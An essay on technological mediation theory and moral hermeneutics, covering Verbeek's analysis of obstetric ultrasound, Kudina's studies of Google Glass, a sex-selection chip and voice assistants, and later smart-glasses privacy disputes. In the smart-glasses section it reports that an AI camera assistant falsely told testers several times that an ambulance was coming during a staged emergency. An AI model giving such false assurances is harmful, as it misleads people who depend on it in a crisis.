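# Technological mediation theory and moral hermeneutics in the ethics of AI

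## Verbeek's theory and the case of obstetric ultrasound

Technological mediation theory is an account, within the philosophy of technology, of how the devices people use shape what they perceive, what they do and how they interpret the world. The theory matters to ethics if devices can change what their users see as a moral choice. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who developed the theory at the University of Twente, thinks they routinely do. In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023), Olya Kudina, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, extends his account to values themselves, such as privacy.

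Verbeek argues against two older views. The instrumentalist view holds that a technology is a neutral tool and that only the people who use it do good or harm. The other view, which he finds in Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, treats technology as a single force that alienates people from a properly human life. Both views assume that people and technology can be separated, which Verbeek denies.

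### Ihde's four relations

Verbeek's theory grew out of postphenomenology, the school that the American philosopher Don Ihde founded to study how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world. Classical phenomenologists hoped to describe "the things themselves" as they appear in experience, before scientific analysis. Ihde gave up that hope because people nearly always experience the world through some device. For example, a radio telescope converts radiation that no eye can see into an image, and the astronomer has no direct perception of the radiation to check the image against.

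Ihde distinguishes four relations between people and technologies:

- In an embodiment relation a person perceives the world through the device and stops noticing it, as with spectacles.
- In a hermeneutic relation a person reads the device and infers from it how things stand, as with a thermometer.
- In an alterity relation a person deals with the device as with another party, as at a cash machine.
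- In a background relation the device runs unnoticed and sets the conditions for everything else, as central heating does.

None of this determines what a given device will mean, because one device can have several stable uses and meanings, depending on where and how people use it. Ihde calls this multistability. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, which opens a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's work, Selinger retells Verbeek's thought experiment about a plastic coffee cup. People will throw the cup away if they consider plastic worthless but keep it if they prize plastic.

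Verbeek also makes the stronger claim that people and their world take on their character within their relation to each other, rather than being fully formed before a device comes between them. The device therefore helps determine both what the perceived thing is for someone and who that person is in relation to it. This claim is hard to assess in the abstract, and Verbeek argues for it mostly through a single example.

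### What the scan changes

Verbeek analysed obstetric ultrasound at length in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008) and returned to it in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). In 2008, the Dutch health system offered pregnant couples two routine scans. The first, between the 10th and 12th week, was used to date the pregnancy and to estimate the chance of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, usually together with a blood test. At the second, at 20 weeks, a practitioner examined the fetus's whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under conditions, until the 24th week, so a couple who received bad news at 20 weeks had about four weeks to act on it.

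In Ihde's terms, the sonogram sets up a hermeneutic relation, because the scanner turns reflected sound waves into a picture that someone has to read. Verbeek asks what this picture leaves out and what it adds. By his figures, a fetus at 11 weeks measures about 8.5 cm and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn. It also appears to float in space, with no trace of the woman whose body surrounds it. Parents may choose a name once they can make out the sex, and a print of the scan often goes into the baby album as the first picture. Verbeek argues that, as a result, parents meet the fetus as a separate person.

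Parents also encounter the fetus as a possible patient. The scanner's software measures the fetus, and obstetricians compare the results with medical norms, so the parents learn about their child through measurements and risks. Pregnancy becomes something for professionals to monitor. A congenital defect, which parents could once discover only at birth, becomes preventable suffering.

Ultrasound also changes the relations around the fetus. The pregnant woman loses her privileged knowledge of it to the people who can read the screen. Others begin to regard her as the fetus's environment, and a potentially harmful one, which gives them a reason to watch what she eats and drinks. Fathers, however, tend to feel more involved. Verbeek notes that employers let them off work more readily for a scan than for a visit to the midwife, because a scan counts as a medical appointment.

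The change that matters most to Verbeek's argument is that parents who have a scan always have to decide whether their child will be born. In his account, ultrasound may lead them towards abortion by giving them a way to prevent suffering, but it may equally hold them back because they have seen a person on the screen. Anti-abortion campaigners use the images for that reason. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing*, an article on laws that make ultrasound compulsory before an abortion, puts the technology at the crux of a "prenatal paradox", a phrase it takes from Taylor's 1997 work.

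The early scan gives only a probability of Down's syndrome, so in 2008 a couple who wanted certainty had to decide whether to have amniocentesis, a test on fluid drawn from the womb. By Verbeek's figure, the test caused a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. Suppose that 1,000 women each have an estimated 1 in 500 chance of carrying a child with Down's syndrome, and that all of them take the test. It will find about two affected fetuses and cause about four miscarriages, nearly all of healthy fetuses. Verbeek says that for many couples the risk of miscarriage from the test exceeded the risk that the child had the syndrome. He infers that those who took the test implicitly cared more about avoiding the syndrome than about keeping a healthy child. This inference is a little hasty, since a couple may not have compared the two risks.

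A couple can decline the scan, but declining has also become a choice, and one they may have to defend in a society that regards screening as the responsible thing to do. Perhaps the most persuasive observation in Verbeek's paper is that couples who want only a due date from the early scan will still find it hard not to search the practitioner's face, because they know what the practitioner may have just seen.

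This is moral mediation, in which the technology helps to shape which moral questions people face, what they perceive when they face them, and who has to answer. Verbeek finds the same pattern in genetic tests for hereditary breast cancer. A healthy woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation can do nothing, have regular checks or have both breasts removed. The test places her in a new category, the "not-yet-ill", and gives her some responsibility for an illness she does not have.

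Over a longer period, moral norms, values or concepts can themselves change along with technology. Philosophers call this technomoral change. Verbeek borrows an example from the Dutch philosopher Gerard de Vries. When doctors introduced anaesthesia, critics condemned it severely on moral and theological grounds. Today it would be gravely wrong for a surgeon to operate without it. The critics would have seen this change as a slippery slope, but hardly anyone now would agree with them.

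The strength of the evidence for the ultrasound case varies with the claim. The claim that parents become deciders needs little support from data, because it follows almost directly from offering them a test while abortion is legal. Claims about what parents feel, or how many act differently, are empirical. Verbeek has no interviews or surveys of his own to support these and relies on earlier research by others, such as Margarete Sandelowski's work of the 1990s. He writes that the 20-week scan appears to have increased abortions for minor defects such as a harelip, and his source is a 2006 report in the newspaper *Trouw*.

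An anti-abortion reviewer of the book for Public Discourse makes a different complaint. The reviewer accepts most of Verbeek's description but objects to his claim that ultrasound "constitutes" the fetus as a person, arguing that it reveals a person who was already there. If Verbeek means that parents come to experience the fetus as a person, the two can agree, and the theory leaves the moral status of the fetus open. But he also writes that the technology generates a new "ontological status" for the fetus, which sounds like a claim about what the fetus is. His example supports the first reading, since nothing in it shows that an image could give or take away moral status. A defender of abortion rights has as much reason as the reviewer to resist the suggestion that it could.

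### Intentionality, freedom and agency

Verbeek also argues that ethical theory has to change to accommodate this situation. On the usual view, a moral agent must be able to form intentions and be free to act on them. A scanner meets neither condition, but Verbeek (2008), in *Morality in Design*, reinterprets both.

Verbeek begins with intentionality, which in ethics refers to forming intentions and in phenomenology to people's directedness towards the world. He draws on the Latin *intendere*, to direct, and argues that artefacts have intentionality in that they direct what people do and experience. He adds that this directing does not come entirely from designers and users. The first cars went 15 km/h, and people drove them for sport or for their health, believing that the "thin air" at that speed was good for the lungs. Nobody planned for mobile phones to make young people stop fixing appointments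 in advance. Verbeek notes that artefacts have no consciousness and cannot direct anything on their own. Strictly speaking, he writes, intentionality is always hybrid, with a human and a nonhuman part.

Verbeek redefines freedom in a similar way. If it meant the absence of outside influence, nobody who lives among technologies would be free, and so nobody would be a moral agent. He defines it instead as a person's ability to relate to what determines him or her. The idea comes from Michel Foucault's late work on antiquity, in which Greeks and Romans give a style to their sexual passions, whereas later moralists laid down a code of prohibitions. In pregnancy, Verbeek says, freedom means taking a deliberate stance towards the scan. A couple can use it only to fix the due date. They can accept a risk estimate to prepare for a child with health problems, but refuse amniocentesis. They can have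 every test, provided they have actually chosen to. They can also refuse ultrasound altogether, though they cannot return to a time when nobody could have offered it.

Having loosened both conditions, Verbeek concludes that moral agency belongs to people and things together. In the 2011 book he gives the example of a shooting, in which the agency lies in the combination of the person and the gun. He insists that this does not reduce human responsibility.

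### The duties of designers

If technologies take part in moral decisions even when no one intends it, then the people who make them are already doing ethics, and Verbeek wants them to do it deliberately. *Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) draws on the book to set out a procedure in which designers anticipate how a product will shape what its users do and perceive, assess those effects, and build in desirable ones where they can justify doing so.

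The assessment covers the effects the designers intend, the arguments for and against them, and the unintended effects the designers could have foreseen. It also covers how the product influences people. A speed bump forces drivers to slow down, while a beeping seat-belt alarm only urges them to buckle up. A hidden influence may need more justification than an open one. Finally, the assessment covers outcomes, which can include ones nobody expected, such as speed bumps attracting skateboarders.

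Verbeek tries the procedure on a system that monitors people with chronic lung disease at home and advises them how much to exercise. Safety and privacy are the obvious concerns, but he focuses more on how constant monitoring affects patients' idea of themselves, and on the fact that patients who manage their own treatment will also take more of the blame when it goes wrong. He suggests that the designers could stop patients from checking their condition more than twice a day, and that the treatment protocol could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

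Ihde, whose own concept is at issue, doubts that this can work. In his contribution to the 2012 symposium, he points out that all technologies are multistable and that designers' intentions have a long record of going astray, and he expects designers to do little better than muddle through. Verbeek grants that nobody can predict how people will take up a device, but replies that designers have methods for making an educated guess and, once they know about mediation, a duty to make one.

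A political objection is harder to meet. Rosen, in *The Machine and the Ghost*, a review of the book for *The New Republic*, asks who is supposed to do this shaping. Her example is a food-service worker whose employer issues a badge that records how long he washes his hands. He has no say over the badge and cannot refuse it. The firms that design such products have little motive to hand control to users, and often want the influence to go unnoticed. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) takes the more hopeful view that everyone who designs or uses a technology has some say in its moral significance, but Rosen's example shows how small that say can be. Verbeek's freedom to relate to an influence is worth less to an employee who may not take off the badge than to a couple who may refuse a scan.

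### Are artefacts part of a moral agent?

The claim about agency drew the most criticism in the symposium. Ibo van de Poel, an ethicist of technology at Delft, agrees that mediation matters and likes Verbeek's account of freedom, but doubts that either requires a new concept of agency. Verbeek seems to reason that artefacts have a share of intentionality because the combination of person and artefact has it. Van de Poel calls this a fallacy of division, because parts need not share the properties of the whole. For example, the fact that he can think does not imply that his leg can. He also argues that if artefacts had agency, they could in principle bear responsibility. Verbeek denies that they can, so he needs to explain how artefacts can have agency without responsibility.

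Van de Poel's last point is the most useful. Laws and social structures shape what people do, and people can judge them morally without calling them moral agents. Technologies, likewise, can be morally relevant without being agents.

Martin Peterson, then a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, is less sympathetic and raises three objections:

- **Artefacts have no morally relevant intentionality.** If it is enough to shape new experiences, then the Matterhorn has it too, since climbing the mountain gives people experiences they could not have had otherwise. One might reply that people make artefacts for a purpose and do not make mountains, but Verbeek's criterion makes no mention of purpose.
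- **Artefacts are not parts of moral agents.** If the shooter remains responsible and the combination of shooter and gun is also an agent, one act has two agents, and Peterson sees no reason to stop there and leave out the gun. He compares Verbeek's redefined "freedom" to Orwell's Newspeak: it does not tell us whether artefacts have the kind of freedom that moral agency ordinarily requires.
- **The theory fits badly with virtue ethics,** the tradition Verbeek thinks suits it best. Virtue ethics asks how an agent should live. If the agent is a person-with-a-gun, then that combination must have a life, which can go well or badly.

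In his reply, Verbeek says that he never meant to make things into agents. He writes that things do not have moral agency, and neither do humans in isolation. In his view, technologies help shape moral intentions by shaping how people are directed at the world. He returns to ultrasound to answer the appeal to human purposes. He argues that nobody developed it to change abortion practice, so no history of intentions will fully explain the responsibility that parents now have. He answers the charge of double agency by saying that people can admit that a technology shaped their decision and still take responsibility for it. He says that his notion of freedom has respectable precedents in Isaiah Berlin and Foucault. He does not address the point about virtue ethics.

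Verbeek also does not fully answer the Matterhorn objection. He suggests an answer when he says that his approach gives technologies an "intentional future", because people can redesign them. That people can redesign a scanner but not a mountain is a real moral difference, but it concerns what designers can do and should answer for, and it does not give the scanner a share in agency. Van de Poel's comparison with laws captures this difference just as well, with fewer redefinitions. The analysis of ultrasound also loses nothing without the word "agency".

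Verbeek still uses the word "agency". He wrote in his 2011 book, in a passage Peterson quotes, that the technological mediation of moral decisions "needs to be seen as a form of agency itself". In his 2012 reply, he still grants things a share in moral agency but denies that this makes them moral agents.

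## Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

Verbeek asks designers to foresee what a product will do to its users and to judge whether those effects are good. But designers, like the early critics of anaesthesia, can only judge by the values they hold at the time, and the product may later change those values. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) try to avoid this problem by studying what people wrote online about Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small screen that Google introduced in 2013.

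### The Collingridge dilemma and its ethical version

The difficulty is a variant of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980, though his version concerns missing facts. While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows how it will affect society. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change.

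Kudina and Verbeek add that we may lack the right values as well as the facts. In their ethical version of the Collingridge dilemma, we do not know early on how a technology will change the values by which we judge it, and once we know, the technology is hard to change. Even if we could forecast the facts perfectly, we would be unsure how to judge them, because the people who live with the technology might judge them differently. In her book, Kudina gives the example of cigarettes, which have stayed practically the same while norms about smoking have changed. The example is not ideal, because people turned against smoking largely when they learned that it damaged their health, which they already valued. Anaesthesia is a better example, because its critics knew that it removed pain and condemned it anyway.

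Ethicists of technology had already responded to the problem in two ways, but Kudina and Verbeek consider both inadequate. In one, the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues write technomoral scenarios. They start from present-day morality, identify likely objections to a new technology, and tell a plausible story about how the argument might end and what people would then think right. Kudina and Verbeek find these stories too speculative to be reliable.

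Van de Poel, who criticised Verbeek's account of agency, proposes treating the introduction of a technology as a social experiment. Society tries the technology on a limited scale, watches what happens, and then expands, alters or stops the trial. Kudina and Verbeek object that this gives up on anticipation. That seems a little harsh, since a small trial is one way to anticipate the effects of a larger one. But whoever runs the trial would also have to notice whether their own standards were changing during it.

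Kudina and Verbeek offer technological mediation as an alternative. They study how a technology and people's values affect each other. This approach is most useful when people have seen enough of the technology to react to it but its makers can still redesign it. They promise only a "modest and empirically informed form of anticipation".

### Ninety-six YouTube comments

Glass was at about the right stage. Google had sold it to a small number of test users, whom it called Explorers, most of them in the United States. Kudina could not easily talk to people who owned one, so she turned to YouTube.

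Kudina chose a satirical video that the technology site Mashable released on 16 May 2013. It lasts 1 minute 46 seconds and makes fun of people who wear Glass on a date or in the toilet, or who look things up in the middle of a conversation. The video had over 1.4 million views and 2,064 comments when she gathered the comments by hand between April and June 2014. She excluded spam, hate speech, strings of symbols and very short remarks, and kept 96 comments about uses of Glass (under 5% of the total) to analyse closely. She counted a concern as a theme only if it appeared at least ten times, but she also gave weight to single comments that fitted no pattern.

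Kudina compares the comments with Google's idea of privacy. Google advertised Glass as a way to put people "back in control" of their technology. Glass automatically copied every recording to Google's servers, and the wearer decided who else could see it. To protect bystanders' privacy, Google relied on signals such as a lit screen and spoken commands, and on the wearer's manners. Its 2014 etiquette guide told wearers to ask permission before recording and not to be a "Glasshole". On this view, privacy is control of information, and the wearer has most of the control.

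The commenters had other things in mind, and Kudina presents four conceptions of privacy that she finds in their remarks.

**Privacy of communication.** One commenter called wearable internet "probably the nail in the coffin of social grace". Others disliked having to guess whether the person opposite was listening, reading a text or filming them. Kudina treats attention as part of what makes a conversation private. A wearer from the American South described thinking carefully about where to put Glass on, and said that an etiquette was "evolving".

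**Limited access to the self.** Another commenter, imagining a gym sauna, did not want to "have some GlassHole walk in". The same person remembered how irritating it was in 1990 when somebody in the grocery queue made a call on a brick-sized mobile phone. Some people threatened to hit anyone who pointed the device at them or their family.

Some responses to Google Glass concerned the privacy of experience and memories. One person asked, "sharing some things are fine but why everything?", and another suggested going dirt-biking without showing it to the whole internet. Kudina interprets this as a wish to reclaim the right to form good memories, and connects it with the legal right to be forgotten.

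**Privacy in public space.** A commenter feared that "everything you do and say will be recorded in public places now". Someone else asked sarcastically whether anyone expects privacy in public. Kudina thinks people do, and that they expect civil inattention, which is strangers' habit of leaving each other alone. Someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, but a Glass wearer may give no sign of recording.

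Better control of information would not resolve most of these complaints. The person in the sauna wants no camera in the room, regardless of who controls the footage. Someone on a date could feel uneasy even if the device recorded nothing. This finding is the study's most valuable result, and it does not depend on how many commenters held each view.

However, Google's definition fits one worry fairly well, and commenters voiced it most directly. They feared that a "data-hungry company" would collect data about their lives and share it with governments. Kudina remarks that commenters connected privacy mainly with surveillance. Those who had this worry thought of privacy as control of information, and they objected that Google would have that control.

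### Did the meaning of privacy change?

Kudina uses the study to support what she calls value dynamism. She defines the term broadly to include cases where a technology reaffirms a value's existing meaning by bringing it out, shifts the emphasis between meanings, challenges the dominant definition, or makes a new meaning possible. Reaffirming an old meaning is very different from creating a new one, and much easier to find evidence for.

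The comments are good evidence that Glass prompted people to express ideas about privacy that they might otherwise have left unspoken, but not that the ideas were new. Kudina collected the comments only once, so she could not compare what the same people thought before and after they encountered Glass. Most of the commenters had probably never worn the device or met anyone who had, and were imagining what it would be like. She calls the work exploratory and unrepresentative, and treats it as a "proof of principle" for later research. Yet she also concludes from it that what people mean by privacy changes in relation to Glass, which comments collected at one time cannot establish.

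Older writing on privacy casts doubt on the stronger claim. By 2002, the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Kudina cites, had already listed limited access to the self and control of personal information among the main conceptions of privacy. In 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy partly because of instantaneous photography. Their article supports the general idea that new devices make people think harder about privacy, but it also shows that Glass revived an argument about cameras more than a century old.

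The comments have two further problems as evidence. The video showed a date and a toilet, so it may have suggested some of the themes. Commenters also did not always use the word "privacy", and Kudina acknowledges that she often inferred it from the context. The dirt-biking comment, for example, could be advice to enjoy the ride. If so, part of the variety comes from how she classified the complaints rather than from what the commenters meant by privacy.

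### Seven interviews about a sex selection chip

Kudina knew of several of these limits. A written comment shows what someone concluded but little of how they reached that conclusion, and a researcher cannot ask the writer to clarify. For her next study, she looked for a method that would let her follow people's reasoning.

Verbeek had recommended conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe natural talk in great detail, including pauses and overlaps, to see how speakers assign blame or claim the right to an opinion. Kudina rejected it because it concentrates on how people talk, while she wanted to know what they thought. Also, few people talk spontaneously about a device that is not yet on sale. She chose Interpretative Phenomenological Analysis, a method from psychology in which the researcher interviews a few people at length, usually between one and ten, and transcribes the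 interviews word for word. The researcher then reads each transcript several times, looking for themes within and across the interviews. Practitioners accept that they are interpreting other people's interpretations of their own experience, and they print long excerpts so that readers can check the result.

The technology was a microfluidic chip being developed in the Netherlands to analyse sperm. Because X chromosomes are heavier than Y chromosomes, such a chip could in principle sort sperm by sex, perhaps cheaply and at home. Its developers had no plans to offer it for sex selection, which many countries forbid without a medical reason.

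Kudina interviewed seven Dutch adults, four men and three women aged 26 to 56, from four provinces. None had used the chip, and she gave them only a little information about it. She found five themes:

- All seven talked about good parenthood, which for them meant accepting whatever child arrives.
- Six talked about sex, gender and culture, and worried that choosing a child's sex would strengthen expectations about how boys and girls should behave.
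- Some saw the chip as part of a social pressure towards perfection.
- Some felt that it interfered with nature.
- At least four discussed how far a liberal society should let people choose.

Kudina reports the discussion of liberalism in most detail, and here the interviews are clearly better than the comments. Matthias (all the names are pseudonyms) compared sex selection with assisted dying and pointed out that a person who asks to die decides about their own life, while parents who choose a child's sex decide for someone who does not exist yet. Hendriks drew the same distinction and concluded that a liberal society may forbid sex selection. Paul saw no difference and thought a country that permits one should permit the other. Lucy found it hard to forbid the chip to people who really wanted it, but in the end she put the acceptance she expects of parents above freedom of choice.

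A reader can follow these reasons, but it is less clear that anyone redefined a value. In 1859, John Stuart Mill distinguished choices that concern oneself from choices that affect others, and Matthias and Hendriks seem to apply much the same distinction to a new case. Lucy decided which of two values mattered more to her without changing what either meant.

The best evidence of change over time is a story Hendriks told about his parents, who are devout Christians and keep dairy cows. When sex selection for cattle became available, they refused it as "messing up God's plan". Then they got a third male calf in a row. They tried the technique for one cow, then for two, and slowly came to accept it. Kudina considers this an exceptionally clear illustration of her theory. Unlike her other material, it covers real use of a technology and the users' views before and after. However, it is a son's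 amused recollection, and it does not show whether his parents came to understand God's plan differently or just decided that they could not afford another bull calf.

The method therefore solves the problem of thin evidence but not the problem of timing, because the people Kudina spoke to, like the YouTube commenters, were responding to an imagined product. A sample of seven is also too small to show how common a view is. That would require something like the survey that the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch technology assessment body, commissioned in 1996, in which 78% of respondents condemned an earlier form of non-medical sex selection. To detect a change in what a value means, a researcher would probably have to return to the same people after they had lived with the technology for some years.

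### Smart glasses return

Nobody could do that with Glass. Google withdrew it for redesign in 2015, brought it back for businesses in 2017, and stopped selling it in 2023. The etiquette that one commenter had seen evolving only ever applied to a small number of wearers.

Later smart glasses allow a rough test of whether the comments anticipated anything. In *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) writes that the industry had mostly failed with smart glasses for a decade, but that Meta's had moved beyond a niche in the past year. Meta's glasses look like ordinary glasses, take photos and video, and let the wearer ask an AI system about whatever is in view.

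The worry about the sauna has returned almost unchanged. On 13 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses*. It lists changing rooms, swimming pools and toilets among the places where using the glasses is especially sensitive. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that Hamburg's parliament had called in September for a ban on the glasses in the city's pools and on its public transport.

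Smart glasses also raise the question of privacy in public. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, Anu Talus, said that even in a public space passers-by should clearly understand that someone is filming them, according to B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026). The board also fears that people will behave less spontaneously if anyone's glasses might be recording. This concern is close to Kudina's civil inattention. Coming from a body whose job is to protect personal data, it supports her view that control of information is too narrow a definition of privacy.

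Manufacturers still rely on a signal to warn bystanders, and it still works badly. In 2013, data protection authorities criticised the signals on Glass as insufficient. Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks during recording. HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, found that 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and that 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reports that in September 2026 a German data protection agency judged the light too hard to see. However, an independent test confirmed that Meta's glasses no longer record when someone covers the light.

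The Dutch data protection authority tested six unnamed models from various makers that autumn. Only one had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions, and five kept recording with the light covered, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). The EDPB's remedies include brighter lights, sounds and voice cues, as Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* reports. Google had offered much the same for Glass, but it left a good deal to the wearer's common sense. The board says that makers who are responsible for processing data may not rely on wearers to meet the makers' legal duties.

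The "data-hungry company" is now Meta. Its contractors can review footage that wearers send to its AI, according to Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026), which draws on an investigation by *The Guardian*. Dent's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026) reports that American senators asked Meta in October how it was reducing the "serious" risks to privacy. EU governments back changes to data protection law that could make it easier for companies to train AI on such recordings. The argument on YouTube had been about whether to buy Glass or give up the internet altogether. Neither option helps bystanders because, as a lawyer for the privacy group noyb told Soares, people cannot opt out of a recording they do not know about.

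None of the comments Kudina quotes mentions men secretly filming women, which has earned the new devices the name "pervert glasses", or an assistant that gives dangerous advice. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports that when Dutch testers staged an emergency and asked one pair for help with resuscitation, it falsely told them several times that an ambulance was on its way. The comments' complaints about divided attention and constant sharing have played little part in the disputes over the new devices, perhaps because no regulator is responsible for these problems.

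The 96 comments under a joke video were a fairly good forecast of what people would argue about. But their accuracy is some evidence against the theory. If devices like Glass changed what privacy means, the objections of 2013 should look dated now that many more people wear such devices. Mostly they do not, so the meaning of privacy looks rather stable on present evidence. Regulators and campaigners may be slower to change than the people who buy the glasses, though, and a study of wearers and their friends might find that norms have moved.

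The later history also raises a doubt about the dilemma itself. Collingridge and Kudina both attribute the early difficulty to ignorance, either of a technology's effects or of future values. With camera glasses, regulators knew by 2013 that bystanders needed a clear signal, and companies were still selling glasses without one in 2026. The companies lacked a reason to act on what everybody knew, which is close to Rosen's objection to Verbeek. A court may now give them one. On 26 November 2026, Dutch consumer and online safety groups asked an Amsterdam court to stop sales of Meta's AI glasses and to order changes to existing ones, and they expect a ruling by 24 December.

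## Voice assistants, children's politeness and Kudina's model of interpretation

Kudina offers an account of how devices might change what people mean by a value such as privacy. Hermeneutics is the study of how people interpret and understand things. Kudina uses the term "moral hermeneutics" for how people form and revise their moral views, a process that technology influences. Her main example is the voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, which people talk to through a smart speaker at home.

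### From a circle to a figure of eight

Kudina starts from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who described understanding as a circle. People always bring to anything new what Gadamer calls prejudices, meaning prior judgements of any kind, which they owe to their history and culture. For example, a reader begins a book with some idea of what is in it, corrects that idea along the way, and takes the corrected idea to the next book. Gadamer also thinks that moral beliefs are inseparable from the rest of this prior understanding. If he is right, people working out what a device is for will also draw on their values, and may revise them.

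Kudina objects that Gadamer's circle, which runs directly between the interpreter and the world, leaves out technology. On Gadamer's account, someone who listens to a song is in a dialogue with the musician. But someone who plays the song through a smart speaker must also word the request in a way the device can process and say it clearly in a fairly quiet room.

Ihde's hermeneutic relation, in which a person reads the world from a device, includes the technology. Kudina objects that it runs only one way, from the person through the device to the world. Verbeek added that people and their world shape each other, but she thinks he did not explain how the world, as the device presents it, then affects a person's understanding. She illustrates this gap with speech recognition that works badly for stroke survivors and people with foreign accents. The example is not very convincing, because these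 are faults in the products, and Ihde's scheme does not prevent anyone from describing them.

To fill the gap, Kudina uses "appropriation", which means making sense of a technology and fitting it into one's life. Sociologists who study how households "domesticate" technologies use the same word for the stage when someone buys a device and takes it home. Kudina's version begins earlier because it has a projective side, in which people form a view of a technology from advertisements, news and rumours, as well as a practical side, in which they use it and adjust. The YouTube commenters who had never worn Google Glass were appropriating it projectively.

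Kudina then joins Gadamer's circle to Ihde's scheme in a hermeneutic lemniscate, named after the figure-eight curve (∞). The person is at one end, the social and cultural world is at the other, and the technology is where the lines cross. Kudina takes the example of someone who asks Alexa for the local news:

1. The person says the wake word, chooses a station and gives a clear command, relying on what she already believes about the news and the speaker.
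2. The device combines her request with its own settings and data, such as her location.
3. The news item comes back with its own content and slant.
4. She hears it in a particular voice, usually female, from an assistant with a chatty or formal persona.

She now understands both the news and the speaker a little differently, and her next request starts from that new understanding. The device is in the middle of the figure, but Kudina does not consider it more important than the other two elements, and a researcher can start from any of the three.

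*Alexa, define empowerment* (Kudina and Coeckelbergh, 2021) reports a real case that fits the figure almost perfectly. In 2019, Kudina interviewed eight Americans aged 19 to 62 about their smart speakers, and she analysed the interviews with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna. One interviewee, Gwyneth (a pseudonym), was listening to the news on her speaker when she learned that such a speaker had recorded a conversation in somebody's home. She found it "very strange" to hear this from the same kind of device. Eventually she kept hers unplugged until she needed it.

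### Abuse, privacy and good conversation

Kudina thinks that voice assistants influence people's moral perceptions, their moral actions and the meaning of their values.

Her example of perception is the image of women. Most assistants had female voices by default and did not object to abuse. When a journalist tested them in 2017, Siri answered "You are hot" by joking that the user says that to all the virtual assistants. Kudina argues that such replies present women as servants who never refuse, and she cites a 2019 UNESCO report that makes a similar criticism. This is good evidence of how the assistants replied, but not of what users came to believe about women. In TU Delft's *This is how digital voice assistants influence your life*, she acknowledges that nobody had yet studied what children learn about women from a compliant assistant.

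One interviewee, Keira, seems to have reacted against the design. She said that if you tell Alexa "I hate you", it replies that this is not very nice, and if you call it stupid, it does not know how to respond. Kudina and Coeckelbergh take her to mean that Alexa should object as a person would. If so, Keira noticed Alexa's compliance and found it odd, which is some reason to doubt that users simply accept it.

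Kudina illustrates action with people's responses to eavesdropping by smart speakers. She points to people who neither accepted the loss of privacy nor gave up the device, the two options that discussions of smart speakers often present. In 2018 the designers of Project Alias published free instructions for a cap that fits over a speaker and feeds white noise into its microphones. The cap stops the noise only when it detects a wake word that the owner has chosen. Other people unplug the speaker for part of the day. Gwyneth did so partly because Alexa kept mistaking other words for its name and interrupting dinner with her partner.

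The cap resolves the dilemma. Unplugging only partly does, because Gwyneth had to do without the speaker whenever she wanted privacy. Other interviewees did not try to resolve it. Keira's family owned five devices and decided that they had nothing to hide. Joanne's 12-year-old sister was frightened that a man might be listening beside her bed, so the family told her that the recording was purely mechanical, though Joanne thought they might have lied.

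The interviews also revealed a privacy problem within families. Keira's father owned the account and asked Alexa every morning what he had missed, so nobody could buy anything in secret. Another interviewee, Suzan, knew parents who had learned from their speaker's log that their children were asking Alexa for homework answers. The cap would not help these children, because the log includes whatever people ask deliberately.

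At the level of values, Kudina is concerned with what counts as good communication. The assistants she studied worked best with short commands and treated jokes, sarcasm and "please" as noise. They also often misheard people, and she was struck that users tended to blame themselves. In one study she cites, non-native English speakers treated the device's errors as failings in their own English and planned their sentences to suit the device.

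This affects how people see themselves, but it has not yet changed the value of communication. Speaking so that a machine can process the words is a skill, like typing. The value would change if people began to expect the same clipped speech from each other, or stopped minding it.

### Are people becoming ruder?

Kudina became interested in this question while visiting friends in the United States. The mother complained that her three-year-old son was being rude to other children in the sandbox. At dinner, Kudina watched the father grow agitated as Alexa failed to dim the lights, while the boy repeated his father's words. *Alexa Does Not Care. Should You?* (Kudina 2019) argues that voice assistants shape the norms of conversation beyond their immediate use.

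However, the boy may simply have been copying his father. Alexa contributed by provoking the shouting, but a child could learn the same tone from a parent who shouts at a printer.

Kudina did not measure this herself and relies on other people's studies. Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to compare their politeness to digital assistants with their politeness in general. James Gaskin, who teaches information systems at Brigham Young University, had asked his five-year-old daughter to say "please" to a smart speaker, and the word confused the device. He and Nathan Burton expected people who were curt with assistants to be ruder to other people too. They found no such link, according to BYU Marriott's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). Burton's explanation, in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Yelling at Siri or Alexa doesn't make you a jerk*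 (2019), is that being mean to a robot has no consequences, whereas a person is likely to get angry.

A sample of 274 would reveal a correlation as weak as 0.17 about four times in five. But the participants were all college students, and the evidence of their kindness to others came at least partly from their own reports. More importantly, the study has the same timing problem as the Glass comments. If assistants had made all their users slightly curter, including those who never shout at them, the study would not have detected this. The researchers called their work preliminary and expected a different result with children.

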